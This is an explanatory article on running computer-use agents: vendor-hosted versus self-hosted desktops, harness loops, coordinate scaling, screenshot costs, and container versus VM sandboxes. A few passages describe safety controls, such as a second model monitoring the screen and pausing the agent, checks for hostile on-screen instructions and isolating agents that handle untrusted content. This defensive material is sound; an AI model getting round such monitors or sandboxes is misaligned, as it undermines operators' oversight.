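# Running computer-use agents on your own machines or in third-party clouds: hosting, isolation and reliability

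## Who runs the computer that the model controls

A computer-use agent is an AI model together with the program that lets it operate a graphical interface. The model receives screenshots and responds with mouse and keyboard actions, so it can use software that has only a graphical interface. The model usually runs in its vendor's data centre, but the computer it controls may be somewhere else, such as a laptop, a company server or a rented cloud desktop. Whoever sets up that computer decides what the agent can access and has to deal with the consequences when a run goes wrong.

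A user might want an agent to copy the figures on a web page into a spreadsheet. The model receives a screenshot and picks the next action, such as clicking an empty cell. The harness is the program that sends the screenshot to the model, reads the reply and repeats this until the job is finished. One part of the harness, the driver, turns the requested click into a real mouse event and then captures the screen again. The environment is the browser or desktop on which the agent acts, including its files and accounts. In this example, it consists of a browser window and a spreadsheet program.

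Vendors use different names for some of these parts. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, calls the harness the "agent loop" and the driver "tool implementations". Google calls the driver an action handler, while OpenAI also uses the term "driver". The division of labour is the same in all three. Anthropic's sample environment is a Linux desktop drawn on a virtual display (a screen that exists only in memory), with Firefox and the office suite LibreOffice installed, which is everything the spreadsheet job needs. Claude never connects to that desktop directly. The developer's application passes each action to the desktop and sends each screenshot back to Claude.

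A container is an isolated set of processes that shares its host operating system's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A sandbox is any environment with deliberately limited access to other systems. Containers and VMs can both serve as sandboxes, but how well they work depends on what they can access. For example, a container with open internet access and the user's documents folder attached is a weak sandbox.

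### The hosting arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the model comes from | Who runs the harness | Who runs the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-managed | Its vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| Self-managed | Its vendor, or a copy on the user's own hardware | The user | The user |
| Rented desktop or browser | Its vendor | Usually the user, sometimes the rental firm | The rental firm |
| Model through another company's cloud | Its vendor, by way of the cloud company | Usually the user | The user or a rental firm |

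OpenAI's hosted browser is the clearest current example of a vendor-managed environment. It is part of the Agents API, a service in which OpenAI runs both the model and the harness. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the customer's application handles sign-in and approvals for website access. So while OpenAI keeps the browser running, the customer is responsible for which sites the agent visits and whose accounts it uses.

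On a self-managed machine, the user is responsible for nearly everything except the model. OpenAI's software kit for developers runs the loop inside the developer's application, and OpenAI makes that application responsible for the session, permissions and cleanup. Starting is not hard, since OpenAI has a recipe for setting up a Linux desktop on the user's own computer with Docker, a widely used program for running containers. The user can watch and control the desktop from a browser. The first exercise uses fixed actions and no model, which is a sensible way to check that the driver works before attributing a missed click to the model.

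When the computer is rented, the provider maintains it, but the customer has to end each session and use the provider's network rules to restrict what the session can reach. Browserbase and Browser Use supply browsers for agents, and Daytona and E2B supply whole desktops. In an example with Daytona that OpenAI publishes, the agent loop runs in the developer's notebook (an interactive programming document), while the clicking and typing happen on the rented Linux desktop. OpenAI advises setting a timeout, releasing the session even when the run fails, and checking the provider's dashboard if the cleanup does not work.

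Some firms that rent out cloud computers for agents, such as Orgo, will also run the entire agent loop. Orgo's customer sends a task and the ID of a running computer, and receives the agent's final message. For the customer, this is much like a vendor-managed service, except that the company operating it did not make the model.

Buying the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft is a separate choice, but it is easy to confuse with the others because those companies also rent out machines. It determines who supplies access to the model, but not by itself who runs the desktop. Microsoft, for instance, presents computer use in its Foundry service as something developers build into their own loop of screenshots and actions.

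The available tool versions and models differ between clouds. Anthropic offers the current version of its computer tool on its own service and on Google Cloud, while the Amazon and Microsoft platforms have only earlier beta versions. OpenAI's models became available on Amazon's Bedrock service on 1 June 2026, with features that OpenAI says vary by region. Microsoft's guide uses a model called computer-use-preview, which OpenAI shut down on 23 July 2026, according to *OpenAI Computer Use Integration*, a guide from Browserless, another browser-rental firm. A developer who copies an integration from one cloud to another should first check both the tool version and the model.

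There are also mixed arrangements, in which "self-hosted" can mean that the customer hosts only the sandbox, or both the sandbox and the harness. It does not usually mean that the customer hosts the model. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes a service in which OpenAI always hosts the harness and the customer chooses whether the sandbox is OpenAI's, the customer's own or a partner's. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar split for Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, with commands executed in a sandbox on the customer's infrastructure or at a provider such as Cloudflare or Modal. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announces a private beta of 12 November 2026 in which the customer hosts the harness as well. Customers in the beta operate the servers, the databases and the workers that run the tools,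 and send model requests to Anthropic or another provider, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Private Beta for Company-Run Claude Agent Infrastructure* (2026).

### Why people leave the vendor's environment

The most obvious reason is the software the agent has to use. A hosted browser is enough if the spreadsheet in the example is a web application, but if it is a desktop program with the company's own macros, the agent needs a desktop with that program installed. OpenAI hosts a Linux workspace alongside its browser, but the workspace is for running code and command-line tools. OpenAI points customers to a self-hosted sandbox when they need their own image (a saved template of an installed system), their own computing hardware or a private network.

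Much office software is available only on a company's private network. A browser in OpenAI's data centre cannot reach an accounting system on that network unless the company opens a route to it. Many companies would rather run the agent inside their own network than open that route.

Data control is the most easily oversold reason for running one's own machine. The files stay on the machine, but the contents of the screen do not, because the model has to see the screen to work. OpenAI's kit sends OpenAI the screenshots or page text that the driver returns, so if a spreadsheet of salaries is open on the screen, the salaries are sent too. OpenAI warns that switching off storage in a request does not remove every form of retention. Renting the desktop adds a second company with its own data policy.

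According to OpenAI's *Agents API* documentation, the service offers data residency only in the United States and does not support zero data retention, under which OpenAI would keep no customer content. Zero data retention remains unavailable even if the customer hosts the sandbox. A European company with strict rules on where its data may be stored could run the sandbox on its own machines and still fail to meet those rules.

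Either a hosted machine or the customer's own can be the cheaper choice. OpenAI charges no separate fee for the Agents API, only for the tokens (the units of text and image data by which vendors bill) and the tools that an agent uses. On 9 October 2026 it also stopped billing for the time that a hosted sandbox is idle between turns. However, the largest hosted sandbox has four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, and a customer who needs a graphics processor must use a partner or their own hardware. Orgo bills its ready-made agent at twice the standard rates of the underlying model. Screenshots are still charged for under any of these options, and OpenAI counts them as image input, so a long task can be costly even when the machine is free.

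Finally, some people want an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware without a vendor. H Company's *About the Models API* lists one built for computer use, Holo3.1, with versions of its family operating web, desktop and mobile interfaces. H Company also serves it over the internet, but users who choose that option send their screenshots to H Company, as they would to any other vendor. The whole loop stays on the user's hardware only if the model, the harness and the environment all run there, and the user is then responsible for all three.

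### From October 2024 to late 2026

When Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on 22 October 2024, with a new version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, developers had to supply the computer. *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, published the same day by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), includes the heading "You provide the computer". Willison contrasted this with OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which ran code on machines that OpenAI hosted. Anthropic published a demonstration that anyone with Docker could start with one command. It ran an Ubuntu Linux container and displayed a chat panel beside the live desktop on a web page. Willison asked the agent to open a website and search it for pelicans, and it succeeded at the first attempt.

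Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the capability experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone", named scrolling, dragging and zooming as weak points, and told developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Its example, taking data from a spreadsheet and web pages to fill in a form, was close to the reverse of the job above.

The announcement also reported results on OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of 369 desktop tasks that run mostly on Ubuntu Linux. A script checks from the outcome of each task whether the agent succeeded. Using only screenshots, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. When allowed more steps, Claude completed 22.0%.

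OpenAI instead started with a finished product, Operator, an agent that carried out tasks on the web. It opened Operator to Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reported that the underlying model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, a desktop test, compared with 72.4% for people. The model scored much higher on two tests of web browsing than on OSWorld. OpenAI used its control of the service to block whole categories of website, such as many gambling sites, and to have a second model monitor the screen and pause the agent when something looked suspicious.

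On 11 March 2025 OpenAI offered the same model to selected developers as a tool they could use on their own machines. It ran further safety tests for this release, and supplied checks for hostile instructions on the screen and prompts for confirming sensitive steps. OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) cited the 38.1% score as a sign that the model was "not yet highly reliable for automating tasks on operating systems", said that mistakes were a particular risk outside the browser, and recommended human oversight. That model has since been withdrawn, but the warning came just as responsibility for the machine passed from OpenAI to the developer, and it applied most strongly to desktop work, which gives developers a reason to run their own machines.

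Google's first computer-use model for developers was built mainly for browsers, according to Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (7 October 2025). The announcement described the model as promising on mobile phones but "not yet optimized for desktop OS-level control". In one demonstration, the agent worked entirely in the browser, copying pets' details from one web page into a customer database on another.

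By late 2026 all three companies had expanded what they offer, in different directions. Anthropic moved computer use out of beta in August 2026. Its *Build production agents with computer use* introduced a second tool, for web applications, which lets the model read a page's structure as well as a picture of it. But Anthropic does not offer the computer tool in Managed Agents, so a developer who wants Claude to operate a desktop must still provide one and connect it.

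OpenAI now sells both arrangements. It launched the Agents API on 10 September 2026 and added computer use in the hosted browser on 29 September. Developers who want a desktop, or a browser of their own, use the separate tool and supply the environment themselves.

Google's computer-use tool now covers desktop environments as well as browser and mobile ones, and the developer provides the machine in every case. Google supplies a Docker-based sandbox as a starting point. Google still labels the tool a preview that may contain errors and security vulnerabilities, and advises against using it for critical decisions, for sensitive data, or where nobody could correct a serious mistake.

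## The loop that turns model output into clicks

A developer who supplies the desktop also needs a program, called a harness, to operate it. Vendors publish sample code for the harness, but developers can still make many mistakes in it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions is a mismatch between the image the model receives and the coordinates the harness expects. This mismatch is a fault in the harness, so a better model would not fix it.

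### One cycle

In the spreadsheet job, the harness first sends a request that describes the task and declares the computer tool available. Google has developers include a screenshot in this request. Claude and OpenAI's models can get one by returning a screenshot action, so their first reply may contain only that action.

The model's reply is structured data. After the model receives a screenshot of the spreadsheet, its reply might contain a click at (640, 300), the text "4210", a press of the Return key and a request for a new screenshot. None of these actions has been carried out yet. OpenAI marks such a reply "completed", which means only that the model has finished generating it.

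After the driver performs the actions in order, the harness sends the model a new screenshot, labelled with the ID of the call that requested those actions. The model replies with more actions or a closing message. The loop ends when the model sends a closing message or the harness reaches its step limit. A closing message is weak evidence that the job is done, so OpenAI's sample programs inspect the page or the saved file before they report success.

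In Anthropic's sample loop, the harness resends the whole conversation, including old screenshots, with each request. Google and OpenAI let the harness refer to the previous response by its ID instead. Either way, the earlier turns are part of the model's input, which affects the cost considerably.

### What each vendor's format requires

The vendors differ in how they format an action, what the harness must return and what should happen when something fails. OpenAI has two formats because its models can write code instead of individual actions.

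| | Claude toolset | GPT computer tool | GPT code execution | Gemini tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of an action | One of 17 named tools | One of nine action types, in an ordered list | A Python or JavaScript script | A named function with a stated purpose |
| Coordinates | Screenshot pixels | Screenshot pixels | Screenshot pixels, or none if the script addresses page elements | A grid from 0 to 1000 |
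| What the harness returns | A result for every action | One screenshot for the whole list | Whatever text and images the script outputs | A result for every action |
| After a failed action | Stop and report the rest as not executed | The developer's code decides | The script or its runtime decides | The sample code carries on |

Anthropic's toolset of August 2026 has separate tools for each type of click, dragging, scrolling, typing, and pressing or holding keys. Its zoom tool returns part of the screen at full resolution so that Claude can read small text. Coordinates after a zoom still refer to the full screenshot, so the driver needs no second conversion.

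Claude often returns several actions at once, and the driver has to run them in order. If one fails, the driver must skip the rest and answer each skipped action with the fixed sentence "Not executed: an earlier computer action in this turn failed." It must do this because later actions usually depend on earlier ones. Text goes into whatever the preceding click selected, so if the click on the cell fails, typing "4210" anyway could put the number in the wrong place.

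This rule protects only against failures that the driver can detect. If a click lands one row too low, the operating system still delivers a valid mouse event, the driver reports "OK", and the number goes into the wrong cell. Claude typically ends a batch with a screenshot, so it may notice the mistake, but only after the whole batch has run.

In May 2026 Anthropic described batching as experimental. It recommended batches for actions that do not depend on each other's visual results, such as filling in several fields of a form, and advised against them for exploring an unfamiliar program or recovering from an error. Three months later batches were part of the standard tool. The advice still seems sound, and a developer who wants to follow it strictly can set an option that limits Claude to one action per turn.

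OpenAI's computer tool is smaller, with nine actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, keypress, drag, move and screenshot. A mouse action can include a list of keys to hold down, which the driver must release before the next action. When the model sends a list of actions, the harness runs them all and then returns one screenshot.

The Google tool has 17 actions for desktops and three more for browsers, which go to an address or move back and forward through the history. With current Gemini models, each action comes with an "intent", a short explanation of what the action is for, such as clicking the search box to type a destination. Logging the intent lets a developer compare the intended target with the place where the click landed.

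Unlike Anthropic's sample driver, Google's records an error when an action fails and goes on to the next action in the same reply. This is tolerable if the actions are independent. If a click is followed by typing, however, continuing carries the risk that Anthropic's stopping rule is meant to remove, so developers who build on Google's sample would benefit from adding a similar rule.

### Letting the model write code

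OpenAI recommends code execution for GPT-6 Astra and keeps the computer tool as an alternative. The harness gives the model a function that accepts a script. The model writes Python that uses PyAutoGUI, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard, or JavaScript that uses Playwright, a library for controlling browsers. The developer's own service runs the script and returns the resulting text and images.

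The gain is clearest in repetitive work. Entering 40 figures takes a click, some typing and a press of Return for each, or 120 actions. A script can enter them all in a single call, using a short loop. If the figures are on a web page, a script can also read them from the page's text, with no risk of mistaking a 3 for an 8 in a screenshot.

But the driver can't see the individual actions in a script. In one of OpenAI's examples for the computer tool, the driver permits only screenshots and a left click inside one particular control, and it rechecks the control's position immediately before clicking. A driver can't apply these checks to an arbitrary script. Because one script can perform many actions, OpenAI tells developers to enforce permissions in the helper functions that the script calls and in the runtime that executes it.

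A script can also fail partway through. If it stops at row 17, the sheet is left partly filled, and the model can detect this only from the script's output or a new screenshot. OpenAI suggests instructing the model to check the screen after a short group of actions, which is somewhat slower but catches mistakes earlier.

OpenAI's sample client waits 30 seconds for a script, but this timeout doesn't stop the script itself. Unless the runtime stops the script at its own deadline, the script may keep typing after the client has stopped waiting. A retry could then leave two scripts editing the same spreadsheet at once.

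OpenAI suggests comparing designs on task success, completion time, number of model turns, recovery from unexpected screens and adherence to permission rules. Its recommendation to use code concerns one model, so it makes sense to run that comparison on one's own software before giving up the structured actions. A design can also combine the two approaches. According to Anthropic, Claude typically uses a command line and a text editor alongside the computer tool.

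### Where the click lands

The screenshot that the model receives is often smaller than the screen. When it is, the driver has to convert positions in the screenshot into the matching positions on the screen.

Suppose the screen measures 1512 × 982 pixels. Older Claude models accept images of up to 1568 pixels on the long edge and about 1.15 megapixels in total. The long edge is within the limit, but the screen has 1,484,784 pixels, which is too many. Since the number of pixels grows with the square of the side, the scale factor is

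√(1,150,000 ÷ 1,484,784) ≈ 0.880.

The driver shrinks the screenshot to 1330 × 864. If the model returns a click at (665, 432), the driver divides both numbers by 0.880 and clicks at about (756, 491), the centre of the screen.

A driver that omits the division clicks 91 pixels too far to the left and 59 pixels too high. In a spreadsheet, that click certainly lands in the wrong row and probably in the wrong column. The error grows in proportion to the distance from the top left corner, reaching 182 pixels horizontally and 118 vertically in the bottom right. A quick test on the File menu could easily pass even though clicks on most of the sheet would miss their targets.

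The 1.15-megapixel limit is an approximation. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule, which divides an image into patches of 28 × 28 pixels and counts each patch, including partial ones, as one visual token. The older models accept up to 1,568 visual tokens per image. An image of 1372 × 891 pixels uses 49 × 32 = 1,568 tokens, exactly the limit. The smaller 1330 × 864 works equally well, provided the driver converts coordinates with the same scale factor it used to resize the screenshot.

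Newer Claude models, including all that support the August toolset, accept images up to 2576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens. The full 1512 × 982 screenshot needs 54 × 36 = 1,944 tokens. It fits without scaling, so the driver can use the model's coordinates as they are.

A 4K screen of 3840 × 2160 pixels is still too large, so by the same rule its screenshot has to shrink to 2576 × 1449. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on the screen is then about 11 pixels wide in the image. At 1280 × 720, a common choice for the older models, it would be only about 5 pixels wide. Zooming or using a keyboard shortcut helps most with small targets like this.

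Despite the higher limit, Anthropic recommends 1024 × 768 or 1280 × 720 for general desktop work and advises against going above 1920 × 1080. OpenAI recommends its "original" detail setting, which preserves resolution, for screenshots, and reports strong performance at 1440 × 900 and 1600 × 900 when developers scale down. One advantage of a self-managed environment is that the developer can create a virtual display at a size the model accepts, so no conversion is necessary.

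Gemini returns each coordinate as a fraction of the screen's width or height, on a scale from 0 to 1000. In Google's example, the model returns (450, 120) for a screen of 1440 × 900 pixels. The driver calculates 450 ÷ 1000 × 1440 = 648 and 120 ÷ 1000 × 900 = 108, and clicks at (648, 108). Shrinking the screenshot does not change this calculation. The grid is coarser on large screens, but even on a 4K display one horizontal step is almost 4 pixels, which is fine enough for an ordinary button.

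### Faults that look like the model's

High-density displays add a coordinate conversion that is easy to miss. A Mac with a Retina display uses logical coordinates for its screen but captures screenshots at two pixels per logical unit in each direction, so a logical screen of 1512 × 982 produces a screenshot of 3024 × 1964. If the model accepts a screenshot of that size and the driver uses the returned coordinates unchanged, every click lands at twice the intended distance from the top left corner, and many fall off the screen. Anthropic advises halving either the screenshot or the returned coordinates; halving both would misplace the clicks again.

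This mistake is easier to notice in some tool versions than in others. With earlier versions of Anthropic's computer tool, the service silently shrank images that were too large, so the model returned coordinates for a smaller image that the driver had never handled. The August toolset rejects an oversized screenshot with an error, which is a nuisance at first but much easier to diagnose than clicks that are slightly off.

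The driver can also capture the screen too soon. A click may open a dialog that takes a second to appear. A screenshot taken immediately will show no change, and the model is likely to click again. Clicking twice on a button that adds a row would add two rows. Anthropic's sample waits half a second after a click, while Google's waits up to five seconds for the page to load and then one more second. Any fixed delay is a guess, since a slow accounting program may need longer than a web page.

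Some older harnesses read only the first action in a reply. Anthropic's toolset makes this error hard to miss because the service rejects the next request if any action lacks a result. OpenAI's format uses one ID for the entire list of actions, so a harness that clicks a cell, skips the typing and returns a screenshot has still sent a valid response. The model then receives a screenshot of a selected but empty cell.

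A related fault occurs when the model requests an action that the driver does not support. Google's sample code, for example, has no branch for scrolling. If the model requests a scroll, the program prints a warning for the developer but returns a result without an error to the model. The next screenshot shows the same part of the page, so the model may request the same scroll again. A driver that cannot perform an action should return an error. Partial support can cause a similar problem. In Anthropic's toolset, a key press can include a repeat count. If the model requests four presses of Tab, a driver that ignores the count would press it once, leaving the cursor three cells short.

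The same Google sample can also cause errors that don't come from the model. Before typing, it clears the field by pressing Meta+A, which selects everything on a Mac, and then Backspace. That suits a search box on a web page, but in a spreadsheet it could delete the contents of every cell before the new figure goes in. On Linux the usual shortcut is Ctrl+A, so the sample would probably fail to clear even the search box.

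Resuming a task also causes confusion, because the conversation and the desktop are separate. OpenAI warns that continuing a response does not restore a browser session, a login or a running script's variables. If a developer stops a job at row 20 of a spreadsheet, deletes the container and continues the conversation the next morning, the history still describes an open spreadsheet, but the new container has an empty desktop. The harness has to reopen the file and sign in again where necessary, and it should send a new screenshot before it accepts more clicks.

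To find out why a click missed, a developer can mark the returned coordinates on the screenshot that the model received. If the mark is on the right button but the click went elsewhere, the driver has converted the position wrongly. If the mark is in the wrong place, the likely causes are the model, an ambiguous instruction or a screenshot too small to read. Anthropic supplies a small program that draws these marks at both the reduced and the original resolution.

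The test misses anything the screenshot leaves out. For example, the operating system draws some dropdown menus, so a screenshot of the browser's page area does not include them. An agent can keep failing to choose from such a menu because it never receives an image of it. Keyboard navigation or capturing the whole desktop can get around the problem.

### What the screenshots cost

A reasonable estimate for one screenshot is 1,500 input tokens. Anthropic gives a range of roughly 1,000 to 1,800. OpenAI counts patches of 32 × 32 pixels and applies a multiplier. With the multiplier of 1.2 used in an example from its cost calculator, a 1440 × 900 screenshot comes to 1,566 tokens.

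The expense comes from sending the same pictures again. If every step adds one screenshot and the harness keeps them all, the first request contains one image, the second contains two, and the fiftieth contains 50. The total over a 50-step run is

1,500 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,500 × 1,275 = 1,912,500 tokens.

At the $10 per million input tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the images alone would cost about $19, before any discount for caching. The last and largest request contains 75,000 image tokens, well within that model's context window (the most text and image data it can take in at once) of 1,050,000 tokens. But the total across all requests grows with the square of the number of steps, so a run of 100 steps sends about 7.6 million image tokens, almost four times as many.

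Batching actions saves many image tokens for the same reason. If the same 50 actions come in groups of three, with one screenshot per group, the run takes 17 screenshots and sends about 230,000 image tokens, roughly an eighth of the original total. The harness loses this saving if it sends a screenshot for every action. When Gemini returns several actions together, Google's sample code attaches a copy of the same screenshot to each result, so three actions produce three identical images.

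Caching also reduces the bill, because the vendor stores its work on the beginning of a request and charges less when the next request begins identically. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price for the cached part. Pruning (removing old screenshots from the history) can reduce this saving, because nothing after the first change can be read from the cache.

The table applies these figures to the 50-step run, on the assumption that every unchanged image comes from the cache. It leaves out text and any charge for writing to the cache.

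| What the harness does with old screenshots | Image tokens sent | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of them | 1,912,500 | About 259,000 |
| Keeps the latest three, removing one at every step | 220,500 | 220,500 |
| Keeps a few, removing 25 at a time | About 1,090,000 | About 179,000 |

Removing one screenshot at every step sends the fewest tokens, but it changes the history each time, so the remaining images never come from the cache. Anthropic's sample code waits until there are 29 screenshots, then replaces 25 of them with a short placeholder. This sends about five times as many image tokens as removing one at every step, but still costs less. Over 50 steps, the saving compared with keeping every screenshot is modest and may not be worth the trouble. Over 100 steps, it is much larger, with Anthropic's method using about 372,000 full-price tokens compared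 with 893,000 for keeping everything.

Pruning also removes information. If the web page with the source figures appeared only in a deleted screenshot, the model has to reopen the page or rely on what it wrote down earlier. Anthropic considers simple pruning adequate for tasks of fewer than about 50 actions. For longer tasks it suggests compaction, which replaces most of the history with a summary written by a model. Anthropic prompts the model to include the user's instructions word for word, failed attempts and the current position in the work. The summary's accuracy depends on the model that writes it, and a wrong row number will cause errors in every later step that uses it.

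Whether the harness should prune old screenshots also depends on the model. Anthropic published its pruning code in May 2026 for Claude 4.6 and 4.7. For Claude Fable 5.1 and the Claude 5.5 models, Anthropic now advises against pruning in the harness, because removing a screenshot invalidates the records of the model's reasoning that come after it, and the model continues without that reasoning. Anthropic recommends clearing old screenshots with a feature that runs on its own servers instead.

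Keeping a long screenshot history can also make requests fail. If a request to Claude contains more than 20 images, none of them may exceed 2000 pixels on either side. A harness that sends screenshots 2576 pixels wide can therefore work through 20 steps and then have its next request rejected, even though nothing has changed on the desktop or in the driver. Shrinking every screenshot to at most 2000 pixels on each side from the start avoids this. OpenAI allows 1,500 images per request, so cost is likely to become a problem there long before the image limit does.

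## Containers, virtual machines and rented desktops

A developer who supplies the desktop can build it in a container, run it in a virtual machine (VM) or rent it. The harness is much the same in each case. The choice mainly affects which operating systems the agent can use and how many desktops fit on one server, but it can shift test scores by a few points.

### Inside a Linux container

Graphical Linux programs will not start without a display, and servers usually have no monitor, so the usual container first starts a virtual display called Xvfb. Xvfb implements X11, the long-established Linux system for drawing windows and delivering mouse and keyboard events. Programs such as LibreOffice connect to it as they would to a real screen.

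Xvfb draws no title bars and cannot move or switch windows, so the next layer is a window manager. Anthropic's sample uses one called Mutter, along with Tint2, a panel that lists the open programs. Daytona starts Xfce, a complete desktop environment. A panel is useful even on a minimal desktop, because without one an agent can have nothing to click to bring back a spreadsheet hidden behind the browser.

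A container's image includes specific versions of the applications, along with their settings. A developer who rebuilds the image months later may get a newer version of LibreOffice with its buttons in different places, unless the build specifies which version to install.

The driver also needs an input tool. OpenAI's recipe uses xdotool, a small program that generates mouse and keyboard events. To click a cell, the driver runs xdotool inside the container to move the pointer to the cell's coordinates and press the button. The input tool, the screenshot tool and the applications must all use the same display. If the browser is on one virtual display and the input tool on another, the clicks land on an empty screen and no program reports an error.

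The last layer is a remote viewer, which only people need. It typically uses VNC, a protocol for showing and controlling a desktop from another computer, with noVNC to show that desktop in a web page. OpenAI has one recipe without a viewer, where the developer looks at saved screenshots, and one with the viewer in a second container. That viewer has no password, so anyone with an account on the same machine can open it, and OpenAI restricts the recipe to a trusted machine with a single user. Anyone who types in the viewer shares the agent's keyboard and mouse, so OpenAI tells users to wait for the agent's command to finish before they type.

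These layers take a moment to start, so a screenshot taken in the first second may show an empty screen. OpenAI's recipe waits for the desktop panel to appear.

### What a virtual machine adds

Because a container shares its host's kernel, a Linux container can run only Linux programs. A VM can run Windows, or a Linux system quite different from the host's. A VM also isolates the agent from the host more strongly, which matters most when the agent handles untrusted content. OpenAI recommends a browser for web applications and a VM for native desktop programs. It describes its container recipe as a local experiment, and advises isolated hosts or VMs for a service that other people will use.

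A VM needs hardware virtualisation to run at a reasonable speed. This feature of modern processors lets them execute most of a guest system's instructions directly. On Linux, a kernel component called KVM exposes it through the device file /dev/kvm. QEMU, a widely used program for running VMs, can work without KVM, but it must then emulate the processor in software, which is far slower.

Running a desktop as a VM is often difficult in the cloud. A rented server is usually a VM already, so running another one inside it requires nested virtualisation, which the provider has to enable. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that shared and cloud hosts often do not expose KVM. A developer should check for /dev/kvm on the server before choosing a VM-based desktop.

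A setup that uses Docker may still need KVM on the host. *OSGym* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for running large numbers of desktops in Docker containers, but the host needs KVM because each container has a complete VM inside it.

### What each one costs to run

OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, normally runs in a VM distributed as a finished disk image without a build recipe. Zhou and colleagues therefore worked out which applications and settings the image contained and rebuilt the desktop as a container. They kept OSWorld's tasks, starting conditions and checkers. To compare the container with the VM, they gave each four processor cores and 4 GB of memory.

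| One desktop | OSWorld's VM | Rebuilt container |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | 31 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Memory when idle | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Cold start | 29.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Processor use when idle | 5.7% of one core | 1.4% of one core |

Cold start is the time from the request for a desktop to the first screenshot. It includes preparing the task as well as booting the system, which probably explains why the container saves only eight seconds. Each figure is the median of 20 starts.

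The difference in memory is much larger, partly because the VM occupies nearly all of the 4 GB the researchers gave it, whereas the container takes only the memory its programs have used. A smaller VM allocation would reduce the difference, provided the applications still ran properly.

If every desktop were idle, a server with 64 GB of memory could hold 64 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 16 VMs or 64 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 106 containers. Planning for 106 containers is unrealistic because the host also needs memory, and a desktop with several web pages and a large spreadsheet open uses far more than an idle one. Each container in the comparison could use up to 4 GB. If they all did, the server could hold only 16, the same as the number of VMs.

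Measurements from working systems suggest a number well below 106. Yan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Sandbox*, ran eight OSWorld desktops at once in a conventional Docker set-up and measured about 2.6 GB for each, so 64 GB would hold 24. Qin and colleagues put 128 desktops on a server with 768 GB. That is 6 GB for each, and 64 GB would hold only ten. These systems differ from Zhou and colleagues' container, so this range is rough, but one or two dozen working desktops is a more sensible starting point than a hundred.

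Qin and colleagues found that processor time, not memory, was usually the limit when each server held only a few desktops, because a single desktop can overload a small processor while a program opens. On a large server, different desktops are rarely busy at the same moment, so memory becomes the limit, and memory was cheaper to add. They estimated that 128 desktops would cost about $300 a day on 128 small servers and about $30 on two large ones. A company that runs dozens of agents might therefore save a good deal by putting them on a shared server, though someone who runs a single agent gains nothing from this.

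### Whether the host changes the score

A cheaper desktop is of little use for testing if agents behave differently on it. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 models in both the VM and the container, with the same harnesses and random seed. They used 332 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, leaving out 29 that are impossible by design and eight that need a Google account.

Each model's container and VM scores differed by 2.7 percentage points on average, or about nine tasks. The largest gap was 5.0 points, about 17 tasks. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The container is therefore a good substitute for the VM when choosing between models.

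The container is less useful for reproducing an exact score. Ten of the 13 models did worse in the container than in the VM, including all nine that scored above 25% in the VM. The three that did better were among the four weakest. Chance alone would probably not have lowered the scores of all nine stronger models. Every model attempted the same tasks, so a few tasks that are slightly harder in the container could produce this pattern. Some of the difference for any one model must still be chance, because agents do not succeed on exactly the same tasks each time.

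A developer who tests an agent in a container but deploys it in a VM should therefore repeat at least part of the test in the VM. The comparison also covers only the applications in OSWorld. A company's own accounting program could be more sensitive to the change, for instance if it needs a graphics driver that the container lacks.

### Copying a disk without copying its contents

Running many desktops duplicates a lot of data, since each one starts with the same operating system and programs. Qin and colleagues addressed the duplication on disk first. Each of their VMs starts from a 24 GB disk, so 128 ordinary copies take up 3.1 TB, and each copy takes 30 seconds to make.

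With copy-on-write, a new disk starts out sharing its stored blocks with the original. When a VM changes a block, the filesystem saves a private version for that VM, and the unchanged blocks remain shared. The 128 disks then take 366 GB in total, about 2.9 GB per VM, and each is ready in 0.8 seconds. Every VM still has the full 24 GB available.

The technique requires a filesystem that supports it, and Qin and colleagues use XFS. It saves less disk space as the agents download and edit more files. Copy-on-write disks don't reduce memory use, because every VM still loads its own kernel and applications.

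Qin and colleagues prepare a pool of 128 VMs in advance to avoid waiting for them to start, then reset and reuse each one after its task. Running so many on one server hit several of Linux's default limits and caused failures without clear error messages. They raised one of these limits, on the number of programs that can watch files for changes, from 128 to 8,192. Anyone scaling from five desktops to 100 may well hit the same limits and blame the agent for the failures.

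The system also repeats an action up to ten times by default if the connection fails or times out. Repeating a screenshot is harmless, but if the desktop carried out a click before the reply was lost, the retry would click again. An occasional spoiled run matters little in training, but in a real accounting system the driver should take a new screenshot before it repeats anything that could add a row or submit a form.

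### Sharing the programs as well

Yan and colleagues designed their system for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks many times and receiving a reward for success. The attempts run in parallel and use the same programs, but each needs its own files and application settings. The system therefore starts the programs once, shares them across attempts, and keeps each attempt's changeable data in a separate "state capsule".

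Each attempt gets its own copy of anything it cannot safely share with other attempts. Suppose two attempts use the same online shop, running on one web server. When the first agent adds a product to its basket, the system writes the change to the first attempt's capsule, and the second agent's basket stays empty. Resetting the first attempt replaces its capsule while the server keeps running. Desktop programs need more separation, so each attempt also has its own display and windows.

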